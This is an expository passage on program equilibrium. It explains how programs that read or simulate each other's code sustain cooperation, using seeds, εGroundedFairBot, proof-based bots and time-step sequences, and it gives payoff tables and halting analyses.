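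A seed in a program's text can't make a punishment unpredictable, because the opponent's program can read it. It can still serve as a public coin, which is supposed to be readable. Players can use seeds for the agreement and a private coin at run time for the punishment. Fortnow notes that combining Tennenholtz's model with the technique from the commitment folk theorem gives a similar result for correlated payoffs.

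The players have to choose their seeds without seeing each other's. If player 2 submits a program after reading player 1's, player 2 can pick the seed that wins. So they must either submit at the same time or use something like the sealed envelopes.

### Why finite seeds cause trouble for simulators

The only problem a finite seed causes for copy-checking programs is rounding, since k bits can represent only probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A finite seed causes more trouble for the programs that Cooper and colleagues study, which simulate one another instead of comparing texts.

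These programs need a sequence of public numbers, which determines how many earlier rounds of play they simulate, a number Cooper and colleagues call the time step. A simulated program is always on an earlier time step than the program simulating it. In the ideal version, there is always some chance of a later time step, so a program can never rule out that it is being simulated and that its action will have consequences.

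In principle, each player could write an infinite random sequence into their program, and the programs could add the sequences number by number and keep the fractional parts. No real program can contain an infinite sequence, so Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs combine k-bit seeds by XOR and use the result to generate a pseudorandom sequence.

But k bits allow only 2ᵏ different results, and one of these must lead to the latest time step. A program on that time step can't be in a simulation, because the program simulating it would have to be on a later one. If it recognizes this, it can defect without risking punishment. Defection may then spread to earlier time steps, since only programs on the latest time step could react to a defection on the second-latest, and they may be defecting anyway. The same reasoning undermines cooperation in repeated games with a known last round.

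Cooper and colleagues expect the problem to be small in practice. A player would have to compute the sequence for every possible seed to find the latest time step, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit seeds. The possible gain also approaches zero as k grows. They leave the details to future work, so their proofs assume a true public coin rather than one made from seeds.

### Fortnow's theorem and the word "pure"

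Fortnow's model also uses seeds and supports some agreements that the commitment folk theorem doesn't. Programs can be any deterministic Turing machines, and players can mix over them. To discourage programs from running forever, Fortnow multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the program takes and δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², at which a trillion steps would reduce a player's payoff by roughly 63%. All payoffs in the base game are at least 0, and a player whose program never halts gets 0.

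In equilibrium, each player draws a seed of n bits and submits a program that takes these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program is its agreed counterpart, apart from the seed.
2. If so, it combines the two seeds by XOR, looks up the result in a table that assigns each string to a cell of the game, and plays its part of that cell.
3. If not, it runs the other program, waits for its action, and plays whatever reply is worst for the other player.

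Changing the seed affects neither the odds nor the running time, so a player can't gain by looking for a faster seed. Changing the program triggers the third step.

In that step, the deviator's program has to produce one definite action, and the punisher then replies to it. The deviator can therefore get at most the highest worst-case payoff that any single action offers. Fortnow calls this the pure minimax, where "pure" means that neither player randomizes. The term can be misleading because it usually describes a punisher who commits to an action first and a deviator who replies, which is much better for the deviator.

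In the two-style version of fight-or-relinquish, replying second lets the copier hold the trend setter to a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The trend setter can do the same to the copier by choosing the other style. Fortnow's theorem then covers an agreement in which the trend setter fights alone 15% of the time and the copier fights alone 85% of the time, giving them payoffs of 1.5 and 8.5. The commitment folk theorem excludes this agreement because the trend setter gets less than 2.

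Fortnow's programs reach the agreed payoffs only approximately, because the seeds can represent only certain probabilities and discounting lowers the payoffs slightly while the programs run. But for any margin of error, there is a δ close enough to 1 that the payoffs fall within it, and the programs form an exact equilibrium.

Because checking texts takes time, the theorem also requires that each player have some possible outcome better than their pure minimax payoff. Fortnow illustrates this with a game in which no outcome gives player 1 more than 1.

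| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The players might want to choose at random between (U, L) and (D, R), which gives player 1 an average payoff of 1 and player 2 an average payoff of 3. But player 1 can also get 1 by playing U without spending time reading player 2's program or combining seeds. Player 1's program must therefore act at once, and to keep player 2's payoff near 3 it has to play sometimes U and sometimes D. Player 2 would then do better by always playing L, which gives player 1 less than 1 whenever player 1 plays D, so no equilibrium has payoffs close to (1, 3).

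Fortnow's programs can simulate an opponent, but two of them never simulate each other in equilibrium, because each recognizes the other's text first. This avoids the infinite regress but leaves them as brittle as the other copy-checking programs.

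## How does a private coin let two programs simulate each other and still halt?

A program that always runs its opponent and copies the result never finishes against another program of the same kind. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) fixes this with a biased coin. Its program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent, and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against it.

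```
εGroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    otherwise:
        return opponent(εGroundedFairBot)
```

The last line runs the opponent's program with εGroundedFairBot's own source code as input. This step doesn't depend on how the opponent's text looks or whether anyone can interpret it.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 1/8, so that it cooperates at once if its first three random bits are all zero. Player 1's program draws 101 and therefore runs player 2's program. That simulated program draws 010 and runs player 1's program, which draws 000 and cooperates. The simulated player 2 copies that move, and player 1's real program copies the simulated player 2, so it cooperates after three runs. Player 2's real program runs a separate chain of simulations with its own random bits.

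Each run must draw fresh random bits. If the simulated programs reused the 101 from the first run, none of them would draw 000 and the chain of simulations would never end.

With fresh bits, a chain is still going after n runs only if none of n independent flips has stopped it. This has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. Summing these probabilities over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives the expected number of runs, 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε. In the example, each player's chain takes 8 runs on average.

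The last run in a chain always cooperates, and every earlier run copies it. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot therefore always cooperate, and the coin affects only how long they take. The action in the ε branch determines the outcome, so two copies would always defect if that action were "defect".

### Why cooperating is a best response

Suppose player 2 submits εGroundedFairBot and player 1 submits another program that cooperates against it with probability p. When player 2's program runs player 1's program, it uses the same input that player 1's program receives in the real game, so the simulated program also cooperates with probability p. Player 2's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p.

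In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 for defecting. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore

3(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, player 1's expected payoff rises with p and reaches 3 at p = 1. At ε = 2/3 it is 3 for every p, and above 2/3 it falls as p rises. So full cooperation is a best response exactly when ε is at most 2/3. With ε = 0.8, player 1 would get 3.4 by always defecting.

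The upper limit on ε depends on the payoffs. A player who defects gains 1 but loses 3 if the other program simulates theirs, which happens with probability 1 − ε. If cooperation gave the other player only 1.1 instead of 3, ε could be at most about 0.09.

The players don't have to use the same ε. Oesterheld's 2022 note on compatibility gives the equilibrium for any two values up to 2/3, as long as at least one is above 0. One player can submit the plain copying program with no coin, because the other player's coin will end the chain.

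A forerunner of this idea, NicerBot, uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probability of a program's output, even if that program uses the device itself. NicerBot cooperates with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the probability the oracle gives for its opponent cooperating, so it needs no chain of simulations. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle's answers in general, but a computable version appeared in an online comment in 2013.

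A forum post, *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. The post describes a slightly different program, which cooperates with a probability ε higher than its opponent's. A player facing that version could cooperate with probability 1 − ε, still be certain of its cooperation, and get 3 + ε. The objection doesn't apply to εGroundedFairBot, whose probability of cooperating drops below 1 as soon as its opponent's does.

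### Opponents that ignore the code

Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε and gets 1 − ε on average, while the defector gets 1 + 3ε. Both would get 1 if εGroundedFairBot always defected too, so the coin that stops the simulation lowers εGroundedFairBot's average payoff by ε.

Against a program that always cooperates, εGroundedFairBot always cooperates, and both players get 3, although εGroundedFairBot would have earned 4 by defecting. In the interview, Filan calls this sad and says a good program should exploit an opponent whose cooperation doesn't depend on the program's.

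Oesterheld answers that whether to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator depends on where it came from. There is no need to cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it. But a strategic player might submit an unconditional cooperator as one draw from a mixture over programs at different levels. The program at level 0 always cooperates, and the program at each higher level cooperates if its opponent cooperates against the program one level below.

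Suppose the player picks level k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. An opponent who defects against level k gains 1 if the player picked k, but loses 3 if the player picked k + 1, because level k + 1 tests the opponent against level k. Level k + 1 is 1 − ε times as likely as level k, so defecting brings no expected gain if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which again means ε is at most 2/3. The mixture serves the same purpose as εGroundedFairBot's coin, but the player randomizes before submitting a program. The opponent can read which level it faces, but cannot tell whether it is in the real game or in a test run by the next level up.

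Whether a program should exploit unconditional cooperators therefore depends on who is likely to have written them. Oesterheld agrees that it would be desirable for a program to exploit them and still cooperate robustly with itself, but thinks this is hard to achieve.

### Tit for tat inside one move

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the tit for tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. εGroundedFairBot does much the same when choosing a single move. Its ε branch cooperates, as tit for tat does in the first round, and its other branch copies the opponent's simulated action instead of a previous move.

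Oesterheld generalizes this to other two-player games. Take a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1 − ε, and a strategy π that consists of an opening move and a reply to each possible last move of the opponent. The corresponding program is the two-player εGroundedπBot:

```
εGroundedπBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return π(no previous move)
    otherwise:
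        a = opponent(εGroundedπBot)
        return π(a)
```

When two such programs meet, a chain of n runs corresponds to a repeated game of n rounds. The deepest run plays its opening move, each run above it replies to the move from the run below, and the top run's reply is the real action. The chain and the repeated game each have length n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, so each player's real action has the same probability distribution as their action in the final round of the repeated game.

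In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes the payoffs match after scaling by ε. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The game lasts 1/ε rounds on average, so the expected total is 3 + 1/ε. Multiplying by ε gives 1 + 3ε, the defector's payoff against εGroundedFairBot.

Other properties of tit for tat carry over to εGroundedFairBot. Tit for tat is a best response to itself in this repeated game if the continuation probability is at least 1/3, which is the same condition as ε ≤ 2/3. Oesterheld also transfers the strategy's exploitability, which is how much more an opponent can get than the player using it. A permanent defector finishes 4 points ahead of tit for tat, and 4ε ahead of εGroundedFairBot.

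But the correspondence holds for each player's action separately, not for the pair of actions. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to match. Suppose both use a strategy that opens with a, then answers a with b and b with a. In the repeated game, the players match in every round, alternating between "both a" and "both b". In the program game, each program plays a if its own chain has an odd number of runs and b if it has an even number. The two chains have independent lengths, so for small ε the programs match only about half the time, and each player gets about 0.75 instead of 1.5.

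This problem doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where correlation makes no difference to the expected payoffs.

### Only the last move is visible

The construction also restricts which strategies the players can use. When a player runs its opponent, it sees only the action the opponent returns, not the moves made deeper in the chain. Filan gives the example of "win-stay, lose-switch", which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. An εGroundedπBot can't do this because it doesn't see its own last move. It also can't play a grim strategy that defects forever after a single defection, since that requires the whole history.

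Running the opponent a second time would start a new chain of simulations with new coin flips, so it wouldn't reveal what happened in an earlier round. Two programs that each ran the other twice might also start simulations faster than they finish them.

The restriction matters for agreements in which one player randomizes, as Cooper and colleagues show with a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and either keeps it or sends it to player 2. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 then returns either $2 (greedy) or $4 (charitable).

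| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is charitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| **Player 1 sends** | 2, 4 | 4, 2 |

If player 1 always sends the money and player 2 is charitable slightly more than half the time, both do better than if player 1 keeps it. But two-player εGroundedπBots can't sustain this. Player 1's program simulates only one action, which is sometimes "greedy" even if player 2 keeps the agreement. To send every time in equilibrium, it must therefore send after either action, and also in the ε branch. It then sends whatever player 2's program does, so player 2 would do better by always being greedy.

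This is one reason why the construction falls short of Tennenholtz's folk theorem even with two players.

### Cooperation with programs that search for proofs

The other main approach to robust cooperation uses formal proofs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) study a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Later authors call it DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of opponent cooperation". The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs.

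One player might reasonably choose a program that simulates its opponent, while the other chooses one that searches for proofs. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the two programs still cooperate.

εGroundedFairBot takes its coin flips from an infinite string of random bits, so proving that it cooperates means proving that it does so for every possible string. If ε = 2⁻ⁿ, the program cooperates at once when the string starts with n zeros and runs its opponent otherwise, so the proof needs only these two cases.

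The proof also uses Löb's theorem, which states that if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the claim that εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DUPOC. The argument takes four steps:

1. If P is provable, DUPOC cooperates, because that is how it works.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot. It either cooperates at once or copies DUPOC.
3. Both of these steps are themselves provable, so arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
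4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates too.

The coin needs no special treatment here because the action is "cooperate" whether it is chosen immediately or copied. Oesterheld explains the compatibility by comparing playing against εGroundedFairBot to playing against a copy of oneself.

The note covers two more proof-based programs. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent does too. Against εGroundedFairBot, the required proof is the second step above, so it doesn't need Löb's theorem.

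PrudentBot is designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. The original version, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. εGroundedFairBot can't pass this test because it sometimes cooperates with defectors by accident. Oesterheld therefore adds a threshold θ, so that PrudentBot only has to prove that the opponent defects against a defector with probability at least θ. (For this part of the test, PrudentBot may also assume that arithmetic is consistent.)

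εGroundedFairBot defects against a defector with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, a threshold of 0.9 leads to mutual cooperation. With a threshold of 0.95, PrudentBot always defects and εGroundedFairBot cooperates only 10% of the time.

Oesterheld's theorem combines these results. If 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then any pairing of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot is a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. The copy-checking program is excluded because it defects against all four.

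Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, because a successful simulation is a concrete proof of what a program does. This is less true of a random program, because one simulation yields one sample, while a proof can cover all the bit strings at once. PrudentBot can therefore use proofs to test for a probability.

No algorithm can determine for every statement whether a proof exists, so a real program that searches for proofs has to limit the length of those it checks. DUPOC still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. But Barasz and colleagues added a note in 2021 that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved, and Oesterheld's note says that PrudentBot's proof search raises open problems. The compatibility theorem therefore applies to idealized programs, and shows less about versions that must stop searching after a fixed effort.

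### Running time and exploitation

For εGroundedFairBot, the practical question is how small to make ε. A small value limits the loss to defectors but makes the chains longer.

| ε | Expected runs against a copy | Chance of more than 100 runs | Its payoff against a defector | The defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | almost 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 0.99 | 1.03 |

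Filan finds the long chains wasteful, since two copies pass control back and forth many times to reach an answer that was certain from the start. A proof-based program's effort doesn't grow this way as ε shrinks. Oesterheld suggests a shortcut using the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. A compiler that detects the pattern could draw the length of the chain directly from the right distribution, take the opening move and apply each program's reply in turn. For two copies of εGroundedFairBot, it could detect that the replies only copy "cooperate" and return that answer immediately. The compiler would have to analyze some of the opponent's code, but it wouldn't need a general search for proofs.

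Without such a shortcut, time limits can break cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the result, and defects if no result arrives in time. BudgetBot can therefore cooperate with εGroundedFairBot only if the chain of simulations ends in time. A larger ε makes a timeout less likely but increases losses to real defectors.

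A tournament of programs playing an open-source Prisoner's Dilemma gives some idea of these hazards, although it isn't a direct test of εGroundedFairBot. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. That ranking was partly luck. Three programs that always cooperated scored 24, 28 and 26, but each averaged about 26.1 when a commenter reran the tournament 100 times.

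The entry with the highest average over the 100 repetitions cooperated with unconditional cooperators and defected against nearly everyone else, after a nine-second pause. Its author added the pause so that opponents that simulated the program twice would exceed the time limit and score nothing. εGroundedFairBot would run this program only once, because the program defects without simulating it in return.

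εGroundedFairBot would also have lost points against the random entries. Against a program that cooperates half the time, it copies a sample that is independent of the opponent's real move. With the payoffs used here, it would average 2 − ε/2, while a program that detected the coin flip and always defected would average 2.5.

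## How can a program simulate several opponents without running forever?

εGroundedFairBot halts because each run starts at most one further run. In a game with three players, a program would naturally run both of the others, and a small ε is then no longer enough.

Suppose each of three programs cooperates at once with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the other programs. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 more runs on average. The average number of runs therefore grows from 1.8 at the first level to 3.24 at the second and about 357 at the tenth, even though some branches stop.

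Let x be the probability that a program halts. Either its coin stops it at once, or it starts two runs that both halt. The runs flip separate coins, so

x = ε + (1 − ε)x².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). For ε below 1/2, the smaller one is the probability that the program halts. Cooper and colleagues prove this by limiting the depth of the simulations. With ε = 0.1, the program halts without any simulation with probability 0.1, within one level with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.109, and within two levels with probability about 0.1107. These values approach 1/9 as the depth limit increases, so the program runs forever with probability 8/9. The game has an outcome only if all three players' programs halt, which has probability 1/729.

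Programs like these have some chance of never halting if each run starts more than one further run on average. (The same mathematics describes whether a family name dies out.) To run two opponents and be sure of halting, a program would need an ε of at least 1/2. To run ten, it would need at least 0.9, so it would ignore its opponents at least nine times out of ten. For the same reason, a two-player program with a small ε might never halt if it runs its opponent twice, or runs both its opponent and itself.

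### Simulating one opponent at random

In some games, one simulation is enough. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Each player gets 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 4.

Each program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise it picks one of the other two players at random, runs that player's program and copies the result. Each run starts at most one other run, so the programs halt with probability 1.

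Suppose player 1 deviates and defects with probability q. Player 2's program runs player 1's program with probability (1 − ε)/2 and player 3's program with the same probability. Players 2 and 3 are in the same position, so they defect with the same probability p, where

p = (1 − ε)/2 × q + (1 − ε)/2 × p.

This gives p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 1 for each other player who defects, so the expected gain is q − 2p. If ε is at most 1/3, this gain is zero or negative, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium.

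The players could also simulate each other in a circle, with player 1 running player 2's program, player 2 running player 3's, and player 3 running player 1's. Both schemes work because a defection hurts everyone else equally, so a program can punish the culprit without knowing who it is.

### The problem of blame

Some punishments have to target a particular player. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game we can call the transfer game. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can cooperate, which doesn't affect payoffs, or punish player 2 or player 3. Punishing one of them takes 3 from that player and gives it to the other. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

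| | Players 2 and 3 cooperate | Only player 2 defects | Only player 3 defects | Players 2 and 3 defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| **Player 1 punishes 2** | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| **Player 1 punishes 3** | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

The goal is for all three players to cooperate and get 6 each. Player 1 has no incentive to deviate, because its choice never affects its payoff. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting. Player 1's punishment takes back only 3, but player 3 can reduce player 2's payoff by another 3 by defecting too. Both have to respond to deter player 2, because only their combined punishment of 6 exceeds the gain of 5.

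Suppose player 1's program flips a fair coin to choose one of the other two programs, runs it, and punishes that program's player if it defects. Player 3's program runs player 2's program and copies its action. To keep the numbers simple, this example leaves out the small chance that a program acts without simulating another.

If player 2 always defects, player 3 defects in response. Half the time, player 1's program runs player 2's program and takes 3 from player 2. The other half, it runs player 3's program, which defects only in retaliation, then takes 3 from player 3 and gives it to player 2. Player 1's effect on player 2 therefore averages to zero. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses only 3 through player 3's response, so it is better off defecting.

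Changing the odds doesn't help. If player 1 runs player 2's program with probability a and player 3's with probability b, a defecting player 2 loses at most 3(1 + a − b). This reaches 5 only if a is at least 2/3 higher than b, but deterring player 3 would require b to be at least 2/3 higher than a. Punishing whichever player was not simulated fails for the same reason. Player 1 has to find out who defected first, and can't tell from a single action.

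### Passing on a shorter sequence

A program's random sequence is one of its inputs, and Cooper and colleagues use this to solve both problems, halting and blame. A program that runs another program chooses the other program's inputs, so it can control when the other program stops.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that this requires a particular kind of programming language. Usually, a program gets a random number by calling a function that generates one, and whoever runs the program cannot control the result.

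The new version of εGroundedπBot takes these steps:

1. It finds the first number in its sequence that is below ε. The position of this number, counting from 0, is the program's time step T.
2. If T is 0, it plays the opening move of its policy π.
3. Otherwise, it removes the first T numbers from a copy of the sequence and runs every player's program on the rest, including its own. The resulting actions form round 1 of a simulated repeated game. It produces round 2 by removing only T − 1 numbers, and continues like this up to round T, for which it removes one number.
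4. It applies π to the complete history and plays the result.

In pseudocode:

```
εGroundedπBot(programs, r):
    T = position of the first number in r below ε, counting from 0
    for t = 1 to T:
        s = r without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        for each player j:
            history[t][j] = action of program j when run on s
    return π(history)
```

Removing k numbers lowers the time step by k, so every simulated program runs at an earlier time step than the program simulating it.

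For example, suppose all players use ε = 0.1 and the sequence starts with 0.52, 0.31, 0.84, 0.07. Counting from 0, the first number below 0.1 is in position 3, so T = 3.

| Round | Sequence passed on | Time step of the simulated programs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07, … | 0 | Play their opening moves |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.07, … | 1 | Simulate round 1 and reply to it |
| 3 | 0.31, 0.84, 0.07, … | 2 | Simulate rounds 1 and 2 and reply to them |

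The program then replies to all three rounds, and this reply is its real action. No simulation goes beyond 0.07, however many there are, because every program stops there.

The new programs, unlike the original εGroundedFairBot, can safely reuse their random numbers because each simulated program has fewer numbers left before the stopping point.

The simulated programs can't detect that numbers are missing. A program that receives 0.84, 0.07, … is on time step 1, and it would receive the same kind of sequence on time step 1 of the real game.

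In the transfer game, the history shows who is to blame. Let player 1's policy be to cooperate until someone defects and then punish whoever defected first. Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. Now suppose player 2 submits a different program, which defects whenever its time step is 1 or higher. With the sequence above, player 1's program gets this history:

- In round 1, everyone cooperates.
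- In round 2, player 2 defects.
- In round 3, players 2 and 3 both defect, and player 1 punishes player 2.

Player 2 defected a round before player 3, so player 1's program punishes player 2.

If player 2 defects with probability q, each of the other players detects a defection with probability at least (1 − ε)q, because all programs run simulations except those on time step 0. Player 2 therefore gains 5q and loses at least 6(1 − ε)q, so the threat deters defection if ε is below 1/6.

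Because the history includes the program's own earlier moves, players can also use "win-stay, lose-switch" and grim strategies, which the original two-player εGroundedπBot could not use.

### Public and private sequences

The programs halt whether the random sequence is public or private. With a public sequence, real programs that use the same ε are on the same time step and simulate the same rounds. Cooper and colleagues call this version the correlated εGroundedπBot.

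In the uncorrelated version, each real program has its own private sequence and passes shortened copies of it to the programs it runs. For example, player 1's program may be on time step 3 while player 2's is on time step 0 and player 3's is on time step 12. They then simulate different histories, but each real program's sequence determines where its simulations end. The programs don't need a public coin to halt, though having one affects which outcomes they can sustain.

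Filan asks what would happen if the players used different public sequences. In a note added to the transcript, Oesterheld answers that this is the same as having private sequences and that the programs halt as usual.

Unlike uncorrelated programs, correlated programs also receive a list of private numbers, which they can use for unpredictable punishments. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the program simulating it gets a special symbol instead of an action, and the simulating program's policy must specify how to respond to that symbol. A program may pass its private numbers to another program without triggering the symbol. Uncorrelated programs have only one sequence, which they use for all their random choices, so they always get an action back from a simulation.

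### Which programs halt

Cooper and colleagues prove that any group of εGroundedπBots halts with probability 1, as long as every player's ε is above 0. The players can have different values of ε and different policies, provided each policy is computable.

A number below the smallest ε is below every player's ε, so every program stops by the time it reaches one. With probability 1, the sequence contains such a number. Suppose the three players use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the sequence starts with 0.25, 0.15, 0.04. Player 3's program stops at 0.25, player 2's at 0.15 and player 1's at 0.04, so no run goes past the third number. Oesterheld notes in the interview that when the players use different values, their programs still halt but are hard to interpret as playing a repeated game.

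(The proof assumes that a program can compare a random number with ε instantly. If the program has to compare them digit by digit, this can take arbitrarily long. Choosing ε = 1/8 and reading three random bits at a time avoids the problem.)

A player may also submit some other kind of program. If all the other players use εGroundedπBots, the programs still halt with probability 1 provided that the outside program meets these conditions:

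- It never runs itself against the other players' actual programs.
- When it runs another player's program against the actual programs, it passes on its own random sequence, with at most some fixed number c of entries removed from the front.
- It starts only finitely many such runs directly, and halts if they all halt.
- It never gives another program a sequence that chance would produce with probability 0, such as 0.5 repeated forever.

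The outside program doesn't have to shorten the sequence. For example, it can run one opponent on the full sequence and copy the result, which meets the conditions with c = 0. An εGroundedπBot always removes at least one number, so the simulations still make progress.

If the outside program removes more numbers, it may jump over a stopping point. The proof therefore uses a run of c + 1 numbers in a row, all below the smallest ε of the other players. The outside program can't jump over such a run, and any εGroundedπBot it calls on a number within the run stops at once. With c = 2 and ε = 0.1, the first run of three low numbers ends after 1,110 numbers on average, although the programs may well halt sooner.

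Filan is concerned about how much the players have to coordinate, since they must agree on a source of randomness and on how to derive time steps from it. Oesterheld agrees that this is a disadvantage compared with the original εGroundedπBot. The results for outside programs show that halting, at least, doesn't require everyone to follow the scheme exactly.

### Running time

The programs halt, but without a further trick they can take an extremely long time. In the example with T = 3, a program simulates round 1 directly, and the programs it runs for rounds 2 and 3 simulate round 1 again. With three players using the same ε, a program at time step T starts 4ᵀ − 1 runs in total, including nested runs.

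Most of these runs are duplicates, because a program's output depends only on its inputs, and there are only three programs and T different shortened sequences. If the computer stores each result the first time and looks it up afterwards (memoization), it needs at most 3T runs.

| Time step T | Chance of reaching at least this step (ε = 0.1) | Runs without stored results | Runs with stored results |
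|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 73% | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 35% | 1,048,575 | 30 |
| 20 | 12% | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |

Without stored results, the number of runs quadruples with each time step, while the probability of reaching that step falls by only 10%, so the average number of runs is infinite. Cooper and colleagues prove that if at least two players have an ε below 1/2, the average is infinite for every player whose ε is below 1. With three players using the same ε, the average is infinite for any ε up to 3/4.

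With stored results, the average number of runs at ε = 0.1 is 27, because the average time step is 9. The total running time also depends on the policies, which process longer histories at later time steps. If a policy runs in time polynomial in the length of the history, the expected total running time is polynomial in 1/ε. For a policy that reads the history once, the expected total grows roughly as 1/ε², so halving ε makes the programs take about four times as long.

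All the nested runs have to share one store of results, so in practice the system that executes the programs would need to maintain it. If each program kept only its own results, the programs it runs would have to recompute everything.

These results on halting and running time hold for both public and private sequences.

### A shared device that stops everyone at once

An earlier construction, from DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), uses an outside device to make the simulated programs stop together. The paper studies games in which players can verifiably disclose private information. For example, a country might avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country would therefore want to let them in only if its opponent's program is committed not to exploit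 that weak point.

The program εGroundedFairSIRBot decides whether to disclose its player's information and which action to play. Broadly, it cooperates if the other programs disclose their information and play the agreed actions when it simulates them.

The device tracks the depth of each simulation, which is the number of programs that have run one another to reach it. For each depth, it draws one random number and gives it to every program at that depth, along with the number for the next depth down. A program discloses without running any other program if the number for its depth is below ε. Since programs at the same depth share that number, they all do this together.

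Choosing an action is harder than disclosing, because the agreed action may depend on the other players' information. The programs are therefore certain to stop only when the numbers for two successive depths are both below ε. Any given pair of depths does so with probability ε², so the programs reach such a pair with probability 1. If one player submits a different program that halts whenever the programs it runs do, three numbers in a row below ε are enough. The other programs help ensure this by cutting off some simulations early, so they occasionally punish a program that would have cooperated.

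An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), explains why separate random draws for each run wouldn't work. The number of runs grows exponentially with depth, and the simulation would stop only if all the runs at some depth drew a number below ε. For 32 runs and ε = 0.1, the probability of this is 10⁻³².

The device doesn't reveal the depth itself. If it did, a program could defect in the real game and cooperate in every simulation.

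Cooper and colleagues' programs don't need such a device, because each program controls when its simulations stop by shortening the sequence it passes on. But they get less information about one another. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, a shared signal determines which action each player should take, and simulated programs receive the same signal as the real ones. A program can therefore run an opponent and check whether it plays the prescribed action. In terms of their own setting, Cooper and colleagues describe this as direct access to the opponents' mixed strategies.

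For each simulated round, an εGroundedπBot receives only one action per player, not the probabilities used to choose it. It can respond to the whole history with any computable strategy for the repeated game, whereas DiGiovanni and Clifton's program looks back only one step and either plays its part of the agreement or punishes.

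## Which outcomes can simulating programs sustain with a public coin?

A public coin puts all correlated εGroundedπBots with the same ε on the same time step, so they simulate the same rounds. If one player's program deviates in a simulated round, either all the other players' programs detect the deviation or none do.

In the Battle of the Sexes, a public coin lets the players take turns. Suppose both policies start with a and then alternate between b and a. With private coins and a small ε, the real programs match only about half the time. With a public coin, both play a on even time steps and b on odd ones, so they always match. For ε = 0.1, the time step is even with probability 0.526, so the expected payoffs are about 1.53 and 1.47.

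### From one move to a repeated game

Cooper and colleagues prove that the one-shot game now has the same payoffs as a repeated game, apart from a factor of ε. The repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, and all players see a fresh public random number before each round. The result requires all players but one to submit correlated εGroundedπBots with the same ε. The remaining player may submit any program, provided the programs halt against each other with probability 1.

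To compare the two games, we need to turn each program into a strategy for the repeated game. After a history of t rounds, the strategy plays what the program would output on time step t if its simulations had produced that history. The proof then has three parts:

1. The real game is on time step T with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵀ. The repeated game has exactly T + 1 rounds with the same probability, so the real move corresponds to the last round.
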